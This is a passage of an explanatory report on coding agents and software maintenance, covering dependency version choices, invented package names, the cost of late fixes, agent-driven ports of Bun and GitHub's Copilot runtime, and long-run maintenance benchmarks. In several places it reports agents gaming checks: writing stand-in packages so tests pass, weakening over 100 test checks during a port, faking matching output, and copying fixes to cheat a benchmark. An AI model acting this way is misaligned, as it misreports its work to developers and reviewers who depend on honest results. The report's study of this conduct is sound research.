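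The choices also varied from run to run. Claude Code did every task three times and never listed the same set of packages in all three. A team that reviews the dependencies of one version therefore has to review them again if an agent rebuilds the program. In JavaScript, each package an agent listed resulted in about 11 installed packages on average.

### Outdated and vulnerable versions

An agent also has to choose a package version, and a model's knowledge of version numbers is out of date. Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 tasks that called for a feature without naming a package, and ran each task three times. Among the runs that used the expected package, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% (42 of 146), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39% (54 of 139).

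The result depended mainly on whether the agent consulted a registry, the public store that lists a package's releases. Neither agent chose an outdated version for Python and JavaScript packages, usually because they used install commands that fetch the newest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, has no such command, and both agents wrote version numbers from memory that were outdated in all 30 runs. Without the GitHub Actions tasks, the rates of outdated choices fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. On Java tasks, Opus looked up versions in 24 of 30 runs and chose an outdated one in six, while DeepSeek looked them up in 14 and chose an outdated one in 19.

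Some of the old versions were sensible choices, because newer ones would not run on the machine. An outdated version is also not necessarily vulnerable. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured vulnerability directly. They gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each package. Depending on the model, between 37% and 56% of the answers included a version with a known vulnerability. In most cases the vulnerability was public before the model's training data ended.

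These rates are higher than a typical project would see, because the researchers used only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability and gave the models no access to a registry. In the real pull requests that Singla and colleagues studied, agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of the dependencies they added or updated, compared with 1.64% for humans. The agents and humans may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so the gap does not show that agents are more careless. A safe version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. But 37% of those choices required a major-version upgrade to fix, compared with 13% for humans, so correcting them later is more likely to break something.

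Models trained on more recent data did not necessarily choose more recent dependency versions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 had the latest training data, up to January 2026, but half of the versions it chose dated from June 2023 or earlier. Training data probably contains far more examples of a release that has been popular for years than of one published last month.

Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped either. The share of affected answers fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Looking up a safe version and putting it in the request reduced GPT-5.4's share from 46% to 11%.

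Sharma and colleagues automated the lookup with a tool that blocks an agent from saving an outdated dependency version and gives the version to use instead. It corrected 39 of 42 outdated choices by Opus and 52 of 54 by DeepSeek. In one of the failures, DeepSeek did not recognize the newer release and treated the message as a possible attack.

The newest version is not always the safest, though. A tool that always installed the latest release of xz would have installed the back door as soon as that release came out. Some teams wait several days before accepting an update, but even a week would have been too short to avoid the xz back door. A two-month wait would have been long enough, but it would also have left Log4j users exposed for two months after attackers had learned of the flaw. It makes sense to install security fixes at once and delay other updates, although a hostile maintainer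 can call any release a security fix.

### Invented package names

Models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. An agent that tries to install one normally gets an error within seconds, so the mistake is easy to catch. But if an attacker has registered the invented name and uploaded malicious code under it, the installation succeeds.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the prompts of a 2024 study through five newer models, producing 199,840 answers about Python and JavaScript. The models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names. In the original study, commercial models averaged 5.2%, open models averaged 21.7%, and the best model scored 3.6%. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%. Open models may therefore have caught up, but the best rate had not improved in about two years.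 The five newer models date from October 2025 to March 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers do not seem to have registered invented names often. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (about 1%) had an owner within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malicious code. Churilov also found that the models recommended at least 23 names whose packages had contained malicious code before the registries removed them.

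The models in that test could not consult a registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested whether registry information helps by giving eight open models descriptions of real packages along with each request. The rate of invented names fell in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. These models had at most eight billion parameters and may have been too weak to use the information well. An agent that can check a name in the registry should do better, but finding the name there does not show that the package is safe.

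Agents can also hide that a package is missing. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small projects that needed a package the agents could not obtain. The agents usually wrote a stand-in for the package so that the tests passed.

### Lock files, vulnerability scanners and maintenance checks

A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, and usually a fingerprint of each file. Later installations then use the same code, and reviewers can see what an upgrade changes. A lock file does not show whether that code is safe, and it preserves vulnerable versions too. It would not have helped with left-pad, because npm no longer had the recorded version to download, but the shop's own stored copy would have helped. A fingerprint would not have exposed the xz back door, because the malicious file was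 the official release.

A vulnerability scanner compares a project's packages with a database of known flaws. Scanners are the best way to shorten the last of the three delays, because the shop's developers may not know they use Log4j. But no scanner could have reported Log4Shell before somebody discovered it. The scan also has to cover every installed package. In the JavaScript programs that Vangala and Malik examined, about 62% of the packages that ran were missing from the agent's original list, so a scan would have had to use a complete lock file to include them.

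Wang and colleagues point out that scanners usually run after someone has chosen a version. By then an agent may have written a good deal of code around it, so a problem with the version takes less work to fix if it is caught when the agent makes the choice.

A maintenance check covers how many people work on a package, how recently they released a version and how quickly they answer reports. Users of Ingress NGINX could have learned of the risk from such a check years before the announcement, because the shortage of developers was visible. A check can also help a team decide whether to use a package at all. The shop could write its own 11-line function to pad text, but it would be unwise to write its own encryption.

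A maintenance check of xz would have been misleading. In 2021 it would have shown one overstretched volunteer. By mid-2023 it would have shown another active maintainer and regular releases, so the project would have looked healthier as the danger grew. Lock files, scanners and maintenance checks all rely on what people have already published or reported. Someone who plans to misuse a project can do good work until they control it, and their record will look like an honest maintainer's.

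## What it costs to change a decision late

Adding a permission check or widening a key may take an afternoon in a program's first week. If the same change still takes an afternoon five years later, a long feedback delay matters much less, because developers can ignore distant consequences and fix each problem when it appears. The evidence that waiting makes corrections take far more work is weaker than its reputation, though most software engineers believe that it does.

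### Boehm's curve and the data behind it

The software engineer Barry Boehm first reported in 1976 that mistakes cost more to correct the later they are fixed, and the 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* made the finding famous. In one widely copied chart from the book, the cost of correcting a mistake in the requirements (the statement of what a program should do) rises about fortyfold between the requirements phase and acceptance testing, when users try the finished program. Another chart shows a hundredfold rise for large projects before delivery. The usual explanation is that later work builds on the mistake. One wrong sentence in the requirements can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

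Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the sources of the claim that issues cost more to fix later. Boehm had combined data from large 1970s systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The individual data points are unpublished, and for TRW and GTE it is unclear whether "cost" meant working hours or money.

Nearly every later citation led back to Boehm. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine "studies" of what errors cost, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Four of the others were invented examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. Menzies and colleagues did find a few independent reports of a steep rise, but also some of a slight one. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

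### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time to the minute and record the phases in which they introduced and removed each fault. The table gives the median minutes per fix.

| Fault introduced in | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
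|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Late fixes often took somewhat longer, but the increases were far less than fortyfold. Across all the combinations of phases, the only statistically significant increase was for mistakes made in planning, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in a requirements review.

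Late fixes could still take modestly longer. Requirements faults took about twice as long to fix in system testing as at the first review, but the times varied so much that the difference could be chance. The researchers also calculated the time per fault by dividing the full length of a review or test session by the number of faults removed in it. Test sessions tend to have more overhead than reviews, so this method probably exaggerates how long late fixes take. For the kinds of faults these teams encountered, the evidence against a steep rise in fix time is fairly strong.

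### What the data leave open about architecture

A program's architecture is the set of decisions on which much of its other code depends. These projects had little time to build on such decisions. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code.

The records also stop before delivery, when customers had not yet filled the databases and outside developers had not yet written programs against the interfaces. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies had reported steep increases even before delivery. That is a good argument against Boehm's chart, but it has little bearing on lock-in, which mostly builds up after release.

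Rare mistakes that take a long time to fix would also be hard to see in these figures. The teams counted any correction to finished work as a defect, and about a quarter of these corrections were to documentation such as comments and messages. Menzies and colleagues report the median and 90th percentile of repair times. If one fault in fifty was an architectural mistake that took a week to correct, neither figure would show it. They accept that the effect may persist in architecturally complex systems, but say they have no evidence either way.

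On one large project, a million-line missile defence system, changes to the design, including the architecture, took about twice as much effort as changes to the implementation and tests. Boehm attributed this low ratio to the team's efforts to remove architectural risks early, so the ratio might have been higher for a less careful team.

In *Measure It? Manage It? Ignore It?*, Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,831 people, mainly software engineers and architects at three large organisations, about technical debt, the extra work that earlier shortcuts and design choices cause later. Respondents considered architectural decisions its most important source, but opinions on this subject can be wrong. When Menzies and colleagues asked professional engineers about 11 common beliefs, the one with the most agreement was that requirements errors cost the most to fix in production.

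In a case like the web shop's order numbers, repair times could stay flat while late changes require much more work. Declaring a 64-bit column instead of a 32-bit one takes one line of code in the first week and about one line six years later. But six years later, the shop also has to convert two billion rows while customers are using them, and its couriers have to change their own programs. A log of the time the shop's developers spent editing code would leave out most of that work.

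### Two large programs that agents ported

Rewriting a large program used to be the standard example of a correction that comes too late. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls a famous 2000 essay in which Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Coding agents have since made some rewrites much cheaper.

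Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, in April 2021. Sumner chose Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Zig helped Sumner build the first version alone in a year, but JavaScript manages memory automatically, and combining the two methods caused a steady stream of leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such errors. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that until very recently the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun.

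In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the translation cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, with no time for other improvements, and says the team would never have done it that way. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but writes frankly about what went wrong.

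The agents translated Bun file by file and kept its architecture, so they did not have to decide what it should do. Other copies of the model reviewed each change for faults. Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks, was written in TypeScript, so it could run against the Rust version without translation. In an online discussion, Jarred Sumner said the merge changed 28 test files, mostly by adding tests, and removed no checks from existing tests.

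The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One involved a list in which Bun stores long file names. An agent left a placeholder in the code that set the list's size, which lowered its limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272. The agents had also copied an old Zig fault that did harm only when the list was full. Some real projects were big enough to fill the smaller list, which triggered the old fault and crashed Bun, even though the port had passed the whole test suite.

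Another fault came from a line that added a file to a list and checked the result. In Zig, the line ran in every build. The almost identical Rust line ran only in debug builds, so the feature worked for developers but failed for some users. A post on wiggels-dev.pages.dev describes a third kind of fault, in which a function marked borrowed memory as lasting forever, which defeats the check that made Rust attractive.

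The 11 days also cover only the time until Sumner merged the new code. Eight weeks later, the Rust version was still available only as a test release, although Claude Code had been using it since June.

GitHub worked more gradually when it moved the Copilot runtime, the program that manages its coding agent's sessions, tools and model calls, from TypeScript to Rust. The move took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of code. Engineer's Codex reports that Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led most of the work with a team's support, and that the models cost about $120,000 and the work took three weeks of his own time. Toub estimated that a whole team without agents would have needed a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

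The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases, so it could put each part into use before finishing the next. The old program served as the specification. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated tests and human review as the checks, and counts 128 pull requests. Those pull requests average over 6,000 lines each. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) notes that no human read all of the Rust.

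Both projects were ports, which change a program's code but keep its behaviour. Danjou argues in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* that ports now take little effort to write, while rewriting from scratch is as dangerous as ever because it discards what developers learned from years of fixing bugs. A port corrects a poor choice of language but preserves most other decisions. A faithful port of the web shop would still have a 32-bit order column and still check ownership only in the browser.

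### When checking takes longer than writing

Bun's tests needed no translation, and Anthropic's move of its public interface from Python to Rust shows how much that helped. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. By April it passed about 98% of the tests, according to menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*, but only about a quarter of the inputs matched when the team compared live traffic. Claude had ported the tests along with the program, and the team found that this had weakened more than 100 checks.

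The engineers then compared the two versions on real requests, stage by stage. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so they ran the model once and fed its output to both versions. Agents investigated the differences and proposed repairs, which engineers reviewed. One agent tried to make the results match by copying a missing tool description into the files, and an engineer rejected the change. Anthropic moved public traffic to the new version in September, according to *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report. Checking and repair had taken at least five months, after one week of writing.

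Checking a change is quicker when the new program's output can be compared exactly with the old program's. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to port part of a JavaScript engine, about 25,000 lines of Rust, in two weeks. The developer required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output and reported no regressions.

Without an objective check, agents can build a lot on a bad start. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes Maurice Heumann's attempt to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game. The agents' first month of code was readable but wrong. They had invented some of the logic and left out other parts, and the reviewing agent had no objective standard for rejecting it. Trying to salvage that month's work took longer than starting again would have. Heumann then added an automated comparison with the original program.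 Restarting was realistic because nobody else depended on the flawed code yet.

### Costs that cheap code does not reduce

A team can now build even a new architecture quickly if it controls everything that depends on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* describes how seven people at Anthropic replaced git with a version control system of a completely different design. They built it and several related tools and moved the whole company over in five months. A similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years, although it faced greater difficulties.

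A post on tianpan.co (2026) argues that the main question about a rewrite is now how much undocumented behaviour the old system has and how easily a team can confirm that the new one matches it. Confirming the match is easiest for internal tools, where the team can find every program that relies on the old behaviour. All of Scion's users worked for Anthropic, whereas the web shop can't search its couriers' programs. A courier could use an agent to update its software in an hour, but someone there must first learn of the change, and the shop has to keep the old interface running until every courier has switched.

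Stored data also limits how quickly a decision can be changed. An agent can write a migration in minutes, but the database still has to convert the rows, which took about three hours in Basecamp's 2018 outage. Better code can't recover facts the old schema discarded, such as customers' previous addresses.

Leaks and outages cause harm that a repair does not undo. After Moltbook's quick repair, users could replace exposed login tokens but could not make private messages secret again if a stranger had copied them. In an outage, customers go without the service until it is repaired, and finding the cause may take much of that time, as it did at Let's Encrypt. Agents may well shorten the search, but customers have usually lost something before it starts.

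When a late correction brings costs beyond the coding itself, faster coding can make delay relatively more expensive. Suppose a developer needs four hours to add a server-side check of order ownership, whether in the first week or after a leak, and the leak costs the shop another £20,000 in lost business and customer support. If an agent cuts the coding to ten minutes, the early correction costs almost nothing, while the late one still costs about £20,000.

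## How coding agents fare when they build on their own earlier choices

The agents that ported Bun and the Copilot runtime started from programs that people had already structured. An agent that builds a program from scratch chooses the structure itself, and its later work has to fit that choice. The most common benchmarks for coding agents cannot measure how well an agent builds on its own choices, because the benchmarks stop after one task.

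### What a one-task benchmark misses

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent receives the project's code as it was before the developers solved it and edits that code, and hidden tests check the result. The next task starts again from code that people wrote, so the benchmark doesn't measure how easy the agent's edits would be to build on.

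Suppose the web shop asks each of two agents to show prices in pounds on 40 pages. One agent writes a function that formats a price and calls it from every page. The other types a pound sign into each page. Both versions pass the same tests. When the shop begins selling in euros, the first version needs one edit and the second needs 40. The benchmark ends long before that change, so both versions get the same score.

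A sequence of tasks can show how an agent's earlier choices affect its later work if each task starts from the code the agent left behind. But scores may fall only because the later tasks are harder. To isolate the effect of earlier choices, researchers also have to give the agent the same later task with different starting code.

### How SlopCodeBench works

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a description of a small program. At each later checkpoint, it gets new requirements and has to extend the program it wrote.

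The descriptions cover only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints, so the agent chooses the internal structure. They include examples, but the agent never sees the benchmark's tests or their results. Every checkpoint starts a new session with a two-hour limit. Only the files carry over, so the agent has to work out from the code what it did before and why.

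One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. Find exact text and regular expressions (text patterns) in Python files.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match code by its structure, so that one pattern can find every call to a function, whatever the call contains.
4. Select code by further rules, and correct matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

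An agent that writes ".py" directly into the loop that lists files will pass the first checkpoint, but it has to restructure that code as soon as the tool must support JavaScript. At the third checkpoint, the tool has to parse each file into a tree of its parts, so text patterns are no longer enough. An agent that keeps the code for each language separate has much less to change when new languages are added. In one solution, a single 117-line function had come to contain almost all the decision logic by the end.

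A careful developer might have expected the tool to need more languages later, because the first description gives each search rule an optional list of languages even though "python" is the only permitted entry. Nothing in that description suggests structural matching, and it limits the tool to exactly two types of rule.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Besides running tests, Orlanski and colleagues calculated two measures of code quality after every checkpoint. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is 1 for a function that runs straight through and rises by one for each branch or loop. Each function f has a "mass" that combines its complexity with its number of source lines (SLOC):

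mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

Erosion is then

(total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has one large function of 100 lines and complexity 20, and ten small ones of 25 lines and complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 together, so the large function holds half the total mass and erosion is 50%. If an agent adds a feature to the large function and it grows to 144 lines and complexity 30, its mass rises to 360 and erosion to 64%. If the agent instead writes three more functions like the small ones, erosion falls to 43%.

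Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

(lines that match a wasteful pattern or copy other code) / (all lines).

The patterns include nested conditions that could be one condition, and handwritten code for finding the larger of two numbers when Python has a built-in function for it. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

### What happened to the agents' programs

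Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6; OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.3 Spark, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5; and Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in about 76%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. The average cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2-fold from the start of a problem to the end.

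At the first checkpoint of forge, a program that manages computing resources, Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function that used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with a handwritten loop and repeated almost the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing a shared function. Copying of this kind caused most of the rise in verbosity across the benchmark. Duplication grew by 96%, while other wasteful patterns hardly became more common.

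People still quote figures from an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints. In that version, Opus 4.6 had the top score, 17.2%. Erosion rose in 80% of runs, and the cost of a checkpoint grew 2.9-fold. The same model scored 9.7% on the larger set, but the problems had changed, so the drop is not evidence about the model's ability.

To compare agents with people, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each. The projects' latest versions averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' checkpoints averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Hobby projects with few followers scored about the same as famous ones, so the gap is not explained solely by comparing agents with elite programmers.

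The comparison of growth rates is weaker. Erosion rose about five times as much per checkpoint in the agents' code as it did per sampled commit in the human projects, but a checkpoint adds a whole set of features to a young program, while two sampled commits may be years apart or differ by a few lines. Human code also got worse by these measures, though more slowly. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects, and 68% of those with enough data ended more verbose than they began.

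### Instructions to write cleaner code

Three OpenAI models also tried the problems with different instructions. One prompt told them to avoid giant functions, long chains of conditions and needless checks. It cut erosion by 34% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 45% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for GPT-5.5, and cut verbosity by 28% to 36%. Another prompt, which asked the models to plan before writing and tidy up afterwards, helped less.

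The code usually started cleaner but then deteriorated much as before. Only GPT-5.4, when given the instructions about clean code, produced programs that improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

Cleaner code did not pass more tests. The share of checkpoints where every test passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the clean-code prompt and 3.6 with the planning prompt. Both prompts raised costs by about 12%. If erosion were a major reason for the agents' failures, halving it should have helped at least a little. Reducing erosion might still help in a program that grows for years, but sequences of at most eight checkpoints are too short to test that.

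### Results from newer models

The data company Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, publishes scores for later models. The table's figures come from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. "All tests" includes tests from earlier checkpoints, "new tests" covers only the current checkpoint, and "core tests" covers only behaviour that the description states or shows.

| Model | All tests | New tests | Core tests | Cost per checkpoint |
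|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra (highest effort) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 |

GPT-6 Astra has the top score with 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Each row reflects only one run, so that difference could easily be luck. Progress on the core tests is a little clearer. More effort didn't reliably help, as Opus 5.5 did slightly worse at a higher setting that cost four times as much. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not yet on the list.

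It is harder to tell whether the newer models write cleaner code. GPT-6 Astra's code has a verbosity of 0.16, lower than the average human project, but its erosion is 0.56 at one setting and 0.70 at another. Snorkel AI doesn't state which prompt each run used, and the choice of prompt can halve erosion. The table on its site also gives a share of wasteful lines higher than verbosity, which is impossible under the published definition because verbosity includes those lines.

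### Missed requirements or poor early design

A score of 15% looks like strong evidence that agents can't live with their own decisions. Much of it has a simpler explanation. GPT-5.5 failed at 167 checkpoints, which fall into three groups:

- At 65, it failed a core test, so it got wrong something that the description stated or showed.
- At 76, it passed the core tests but failed others for the current checkpoint, such as unusual inputs or error messages.
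- At 26, it passed everything new and failed only tests from earlier checkpoints.

Only the last group, 26 cases or about a sixth of the failures, would have passed if the benchmark had not checked earlier requirements. In some, the agent broke a feature that had worked. In others, it missed a requirement at the outset and never fixed the mistake because nobody pointed it out.

Such misses accumulate even if the agent never gets worse. Suppose an agent has a 28% chance of passing the new tests at each checkpoint, independent of earlier results, and never repairs an old fault. Its chance of having everything right is 28% at the first checkpoint, 8% at the second and 2% at the third. Over five checkpoints, that averages just under 8%. GPT-5.5's 14.8% is higher, probably because its successes cluster in the easier problems. We would therefore expect a low overall score from an agent that often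 misses details, so the score alone can't show that earlier code made later work harder.

Early design could still have caused many of the other 141 failures, if a tangled program made the new feature harder to add. Orlanski and colleagues compared erosion at one checkpoint with results at the next. The correlation between erosion and the share of tests passed was −0.018, practically zero, and it stayed weak under other definitions of erosion. The data provide no evidence that eroded programs fail more often, though stronger models may write more complicated programs and still pass more tests, which could hide a real effect.

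Erosion correlated somewhat more strongly with the cost of the next checkpoint, at 0.167, but the number of lines of code correlated far more strongly, at 0.502. An agent has to read more code as a program grows, and even a well-designed program grows when it gains features, so some of the 2.2-fold increase in cost was unavoidable.

Both quality measures are also only proxies for how hard a program is to change. Hugging Face's transformers library, one of the most popular machine-learning projects, has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the average agent's. Its code is repetitive because each model architecture has its own file, so developers can edit one architecture without affecting the others.

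The agents had little reason to prepare for later requests. The standard prompt told them to write a program that met the description completely and added, "That is all you need to do." Neither of the other prompts mentioned at the outset that more requirements would follow. A human developer with the same instructions might also have hard-coded ".py" in the loop.

### The same task from two starting points

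*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents' code makes later work harder, using 100 sequences of changes from 50 Python projects. Each sequence consists of three changes that the project's developers really made. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier code and once from its own.

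Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Success on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents started from their own code, with a drop in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. On the first change, where the starting code was identical, the own-code runs scored 1.8 points higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the later gap.

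The table uses a stricter standard, under which the agent must complete the new task and leave all earlier tests passing. It splits the results by whether the agent's own code passed the earlier tests before the new task began.

| Agent's own code at the start | Attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
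| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All attempts | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

When their earlier work was correct, agents did as well building on their own code as on the developers' code. This is the best evidence so far in the agents' favour. The result holds after excluding the few cases in which the agent had already done the next task by accident. The remaining data rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a disadvantage of more than about half a percentage point from building on their own code.

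The large loss in the other row follows partly from the definition of success, since an agent that inherits a failing test can't succeed without repairing it. The agents never saw these tests, and nobody asked them to fix old faults. But the faults also hindered the new task, which agents completed 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

In one case, an agent worked on a library that reads files that list code changes. It had to add a way to read such a list from a piece of text. The agent split the text into lines but lost the line endings, so its code failed the hidden tests. Its next task was to let another part of the library accept text. It did this correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it copied the faulty method and failed again.

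Some inherited failures were not mistakes of this kind. In 28% of the failures, the agent had produced no usable change. In another 26%, the tests required names or parameters that the agent's code lacked, and some of those names may simply have been the developers' choice. When Pan and colleagues counted only cases in which the code ran and gave wrong results, performance on the new task was still 4.4 points lower.

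Some decisions passed their tests and caused trouble later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped a function called xrange. The library's developers had defined the old name once for the whole file. The agent replaced xrange only in the places that the task used, and passed the tests for that change and the next. By the third change, the file contained newer project code that relied on the developers' definition, and eight of ten tests failed. The feedback was delayed by two changes, although the comparison was slightly unfair because other people had written the newer code to fit the developers' version.

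These harms were offset by cases where the agents' earlier code happened to help. When that code had passed its tests, agents solved 36 tasks only when building on the developers' code and 53 only when building on their own. Pan and colleagues checked six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and none predicted which changes would cause harm. Agents were more likely to solve a task, and used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process), when an earlier change had touched the functions involved.

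These results fit the count of GPT-5.5's failures. Over a few steps, agents lose more from requirements they missed than from awkward structure. This study doesn't settle whether the same is true for larger designs, because its typical change was 17 lines long and went into a program that people had organised. No agent had to choose a schema or an architecture and then build on it. A more direct test would be to run SlopCodeBench's later checkpoints starting from a human's well-designed solution, but nobody has done that yet.

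### Other benchmarks of long-run maintenance

Other benchmarks also show lower scores on longer work, but they provide less evidence about the cause. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks, each of which requires an agent to do the work of an entire software release, involving 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 completed 23% of them, compared with 73% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks come from the histories of mature projects, so the drop mainly reflects how much an agent has to do at once.

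*SWE-Milestone* (2026) carries the agent's code forward through 98 milestones. Orlanski and colleagues report that its pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. *SWE-Milestone* has no matching runs that start from the developers' code at each step, so harder tasks could explain some of the fall.

*SWE-CI* (2026) evaluates an agent's code by whether later changes to it work, so it doesn't rely on measures such as erosion. Across 20 models from eight companies, the main weakness was regressions, in which a change breaks something that used to work. Pan and colleagues found much the same with different projects, and they advise running the tests from earlier tasks after every change. This takes little effort when the tests exist, and a project's developers normally have them, but the agents in these benchmarks did not.

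### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers have reason to look for code that will cause trouble later, because they will have to look after it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified without telling them who had written each one. Almost all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

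Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them human patches that the same projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. After adjusting for that, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests, which is considerably lower than the unadjusted rate.

The maintainers rejected patches for poor style, but also for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. In the last two cases, the tests had missed an existing fault, not a design problem that would emerge later. When the maintainers objected to quality, they were predicting that the code would be a burden, and METR did not follow the patches to see whether they were right.

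The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, so the share of rejections may well have fallen since.

Maintainers have been more willing to accept agents' code in everyday use. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of the AI code editor Cursor, cites a separate study in which projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. Those developers chose suitable tasks and could correct the code before and after submitting it. The two figures are compatible if a patch that passes its tests still needs a person's guidance to become one that maintainers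 want to keep.

Newer benchmarks are meant to score such judgments. For FrontierCode, Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers define what they would accept in their own projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models of the time struggled. In Senior SWE-bench, a solution must be correct and meet a standard of good taste. According to Snorkel AI's *agentic Coding LEADERBOARDS*, Claude Opus 5.5 did both on 39% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 37%. Snorkel removed five tasks from the score because some agents had cheated by copying fixes from newer releases of the software. Neither benchmark tests whether the accepted code is easier to extend.

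### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

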